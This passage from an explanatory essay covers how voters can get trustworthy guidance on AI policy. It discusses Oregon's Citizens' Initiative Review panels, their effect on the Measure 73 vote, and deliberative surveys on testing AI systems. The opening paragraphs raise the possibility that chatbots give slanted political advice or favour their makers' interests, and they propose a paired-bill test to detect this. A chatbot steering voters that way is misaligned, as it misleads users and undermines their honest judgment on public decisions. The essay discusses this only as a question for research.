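Researchers could test for a maker's influence by asking each chatbot about the same bill twice, once with the bill restricting its own maker and once with it restricting only a competitor. If ChatGPT found more faults in rules for OpenAI than in identical rules for Google, and Gemini did the reverse, the companies' interests would be the likely explanation. None of the studies described here made this comparison. The German study covered taxes, immigration and climate, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's covered economics, so neither can show whether chatbots favor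 their makers. They do show that a chatbot can give slanted advice without an obvious commercial motive, so an unfavorable answer about AI regulation would not be enough to prove that a company had arranged it.

A voter can reduce the problem by asking for facts instead of a recommendation, as Zhu advises. Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that Michel Schimpf and other researchers built for the 2025 German election, answers from party manifestos and attributes each claim to the party that made it. It also tells the user when a manifesto doesn't cover a subject. A similar tool could tell a voter what Sanders's bill would prohibit, who supports it and what its opponents say. She could check those answers against the bill and the speakers' own statements, but she couldn't check a chatbot's estimate of how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

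## Citizen panels that advise other voters

A voter who can't check a chatbot's answers might prefer to hear from people like herself who have had time to study the question. Oregon tried to give voters that kind of cue in 2010 with the Citizens' Initiative Review. Twenty-four voters, chosen to mirror the state, spent five days hearing both sides of a ballot measure and wrote a page about it. The state printed the page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. The review is one kind of minipublic, a small group of citizens, chosen largely by lot, that studies an issue and reports on it.

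The communication scholar John Gastil had proposed something similar in a 2000 book. *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) explains that he wanted to follow Lupia's recommendation, made after studying the 1988 insurance vote, to give voters more credible signals instead of trying to teach everyone about politics. Gastil also led the research on whether the reviews work, so he was evaluating a version of his own idea, though he used public research money, not the organizers'.

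### How a panel works

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* sets out the current procedure, which is close to the one Oregon tried in 2010:

1. A state commission picks one or more initiatives, considering their cost, whether they would amend the constitution and whether it can afford a review.
2. It selects 18 to 24 voters from a representative sample, balances them by residence, party, voting history and age, and pays them for their time.
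3. The measure's sponsors name two people to argue for it, and the commission names two to argue against it.
4. The panel holds public hearings over three to five days. Each side gets equal time unless most panelists decide otherwise.
5. The panelists write their key findings, a case for the measure and a case against it, each in no more than 250 words.
6. The advocates comment on the drafts, and the panel decides whether to change them.

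Such a panel meets most of Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for a source worth believing. After several days of hearings, its members know far more about the measure than most voters. They will live under the same law as everyone else, and they aren't running for office. The commission can't take money from political committees, company treasuries or unions. Panelists face no penalty for a false statement, but opponents read their drafts looking for one. In 2010 this checking caught a large numerical error before the page went to print.

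Shared interests are the least certain condition. All the panelists who studied a 2010 sentencing measure wanted to be safe and to spend public money carefully, but they disagreed about how much to spend on safety. A voter willing to spend more than most of the panelists were could reasonably reject their conclusion and still use their facts.

She also has to allow for luck in who gets picked. Suppose 55% of Oregonians would oppose a measure after a week of study. A majority of a random panel of 24 would still support it about a quarter of the time, so a 13 to 11 vote is very weak evidence of informed opinion. A 21 to 3 vote against the measure is much stronger evidence, because if informed opinion were evenly split, only about one panel in 7,000 would oppose it by that much. Both figures assume that panelists make up their minds independently, which they don't, because they spend a week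 together hearing the same witnesses.

### The 2010 sentencing measure

Measure 73 proposed minimum sentences of 25 years for repeat offenders in major sex crimes and 90 days for a third drunk-driving conviction. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) reports that between 67% and 73% of voters supported it in September 2010. Most panelists arrived undecided, and the panel ended up opposing it by 21 to 3.

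On their page, reprinted in a collection of statements from the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), they told voters that mandatory minimum sentences had not significantly deterred these crimes. They also warned that 15-year-olds could face the 25-year minimum. The three supporters replied that the measure targeted only repeat offenders and would use 0.2% of the state's general fund. They had considered adding the sponsors' claim that every dollar spent on prison saves four dollars, but left it out because they couldn't verify it and had seen another estimate that put the savings at $1.03.

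Gastil and Knobloch's *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (2021) describes an experiment in the last weeks of the campaign with 431 Oregonians who had not yet voted or read the pamphlet. The researchers showed randomly chosen groups different pages from it, or nothing, and asked how they planned to vote. Among people who had decided, 40.5% of those who read the panel's page planned to vote yes, compared with about two-thirds of each other group.

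Those percentages leave out anyone undecided. The table includes them, using the share of each group that had decided.

| What people saw | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 17% | 44% |
| A letter introducing the pamphlet | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| The official summary and cost estimate | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| The panel's page | 18% | 27% | 55% |

The panel's page cut support by about 21 points compared with seeing nothing, but only half of that drop became opposition, and the rest became indecision. The official summary instead made people more confident. Two-thirds of its readers felt they knew enough to vote, compared with fewer than half of those who read the panel's page. More doubt may have been sensible, since the measure had consequences that even its sponsors hadn't fully considered.

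The page most influenced people who had been unsure in August. Among those who reached a decision, 78% of the page's readers opposed the measure, compared with 47% in the other groups. Among early supporters, 71% of readers still supported it, compared with 88% of those who saw something else.

The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not, because only about 50 people who read the page had decided how to vote. They also answered right after the researchers showed them the page, whereas voters at home can skip it.

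Gastil and Knobloch also ran a telephone survey that compared pamphlet readers who had and had not read the panel's page. Among those who had not, 61% rejected the statement that longer mandatory sentences do little to deter crime, compared with 41% of those who had. Those who had read the page also knew more about several other points, including some that favored the measure. But a trusted page can also spread mistakes. On a second measure, about medical marijuana, readers of the panel's page were more likely to believe that current law forced many patients onto the black market, which Gastil and Knobloch consider a modest exaggeration.

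*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, by Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed version of this research and covers both surveys. According to Gastil's summary, the page changed people's knowledge, their intended votes and how they weighed competing values in the experiment, while the telephone results were mixed. In a 2012 experiment on another ballot measure, people who read a panel's page answered about four in ten factual questions correctly, roughly twice as many as people who read nothing.

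### Following the panel or reading its reasons

The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue that minipublics can serve as trusted proxies. Politicians and campaign groups have their own goals, but members of a minipublic are ordinary citizens with time to learn and no career at stake. A voter can therefore treat the panel's conclusion as an estimate of how she would vote if she were well informed.

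MacKenzie and Warren's main example was an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia that recommended a new voting system in 2004. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported the new system, just short of the 60% it needed. Surveys found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, but they may have differed from other voters in other ways too.

Oregon voters don't seem to have used the panels as proxies often. In the final week of the 2010 campaign, more than half of the people who had read a panel's page did not know which side the panel took. Most of those who tried to remember got it wrong, and a majority said the panel's vote made no difference to them.

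The marijuana measure provides a rough test of whether readers follow the panel's majority. The panel supported the measure by 13 to 11 but began its findings with a warning that the measure was unclear about regulation and enforcement. If people who read the page had been following the majority, they should have been more likely to support the measure than similar people who had not read it, but the telephone survey found they were less likely to. Gastil set out to create a voting cue and concluded that he had helped create a "voting aid" instead.

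The sentencing experiment can't separate the effect of the panel's vote from the effect of its reasons, because everyone who saw the vote also saw the reasons. Researchers could show one group the reasons without the vote, a second group the vote without the reasons, and a third group the same reasons under a campaign group's name. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much it matters that fellow citizens wrote the reasons.

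### Who notices, and who chooses the witnesses

A panel can't help voters who never hear of it. In the last week of the 2010 campaign, 42% of likely voters were at least somewhat aware of the review. Gastil reports that 52% had learned of it by the time they voted in 2012. Voters seem to overreport reading the panel's findings. Of the people who had already voted in 2010, 87% said they had used the pamphlet, and three-quarters of those said they had read the panel's page on sentencing. That comes to about 65% of this group, well above the share of likely voters who had heard of the review.

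Gastil and Knobloch made a rough estimate of the effect on the election, adjusted to match the actual result:

| Contact with the panel's page on Measure 73 | Share of voters | Support for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of it | 60% | 66% |
| Considered it partly | 20% | 50% |
| Read it thoroughly | 20% | 35% |

Together these give the 57% vote that passed the measure. If everyone had voted like the thorough readers, it would have failed badly, so the panel's limited reach may have mattered more than whether its page persuaded people.

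The page was also less useful to the people who needed it most, those who knew little about politics. Of these readers, 37% said a panel's page had made them consider something new, compared with 58% of those who knew a lot. Lau and Redlawsk found a similar pattern with ordinary shortcuts.

Organizers can influence a panel through the witnesses and the rules. In 2010 the panelists did not always learn whether a witness supported or opposed the measure, even when the witness had worked closely with its advocates. One witness had not read the measure. Most of the sentencing panel wanted to tell voters that Measure 73 improperly combined two unrelated crimes, but the organizers ruled this out because the law required that section of the page to be neutral. Gastil and Knobloch found little sign of bias in the proceedings and recommended telling panelists which side had suggested each witness.

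The losing side may also refuse to accept the result. As the case for Measure 73 weakened, its advocates threatened to walk out, issued a critical press release and told the panelists that the subject was too complex for them. The page still changed voters' minds, but neither party had attacked the review. In 2012 only one voter in ten had no trust in the review, though most of the others trusted it just "a little". If party leaders told their supporters that a panel was rigged, the panel could lose influence with them, as climate scientists have with many Republicans.

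The review's immediate problem has been money. Oregon made it permanent in 2011. According to the Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020), it depends entirely on foundations and individual donors, and a lack of funding prevented statewide reviews in 2018 and 2020. A 2025 document from the Oregon Legislature says the commission has not operated since the 2015–17 budget period. The ban on party, company and union money makes a panel harder to fund, though it also makes it easier to trust. In 2026 a working commission would have had nothing to review because, for the first time since 1966, no initiative reached Oregon's ballot, according to News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become a playground for political weirdness* (2026).

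### Hearing both sides on AI

Minipublics have discussed AI, but not to advise voters on a ballot measure. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to write recommendations on AI for the European Union. A year earlier, Meta and Stanford University held online discussions about AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries. Meta makes such chatbots, and Oregon's rules would have barred it from funding a panel.

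A deliberative survey, which gives each person information and arguments before asking for an opinion, is cheaper than a citizen panel. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports one that the University of Maryland conducted with 1,202 American adults. One proposal in the survey would require AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before being used. The government or an approved outside body would run the tests.

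Unlike an ordinary poll, the questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), first had people read about AI's benefits and dangers and about what the tests would cover. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order, before giving their own view. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. The table lists some of the arguments and how many people found each one convincing.

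| Argument | Side | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| AI errors have already caused widespread harm | For | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| Officials could build their own political bias into the tests | Against | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Companies can deal with risks faster than the government | Against | 64% | 69% | 60% |
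| Companies have their own reasons not to harm customers | Against | 59% | 66% | 54% |

At least half of the respondents must have found both the first and third arguments convincing. After reading five objections, 79% favored the tests, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. An ordinary poll can produce similar numbers, but it can't show whether supporters would keep their opinion after hearing a good objection.

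The survey doesn't show that the arguments changed anyone's mind, because no comparison group answered without reading them. The 2026 poll about Trump's plan presented no arguments, and Republicans were about as supportive of pre-release testing there, although that plan dealt with national security risks. Respondents also spent only about 20 minutes on the whole survey. Unlike Oregon's panelists, they couldn't question a witness, ask for a source or hear how someone with different values saw the problem.

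The arguments about testing named no party, so Republicans and Democrats had no party cue when they agreed. They might not agree in a campaign where their leaders took opposite sides.

The choice of questions matters too. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (October 2026) reported that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, with AI among the topics. But its researchers had chosen those policies because earlier surveys had found support for them in both parties. The results are good evidence of agreement on those policies, but they can't show how common such agreement is.

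None of the Maryland questions about testing dealt with superintelligence. A panel on Sanders's ban could help voters by questioning experts about the danger of superintelligence and then judging, as ordinary citizens, how much risk is acceptable. But the experts' estimates of the danger differ more than a hundredfold, and the panel's members would not learn from a few days of hearings which expert was right. Their vote might then depend heavily on which experts the organizers invited.
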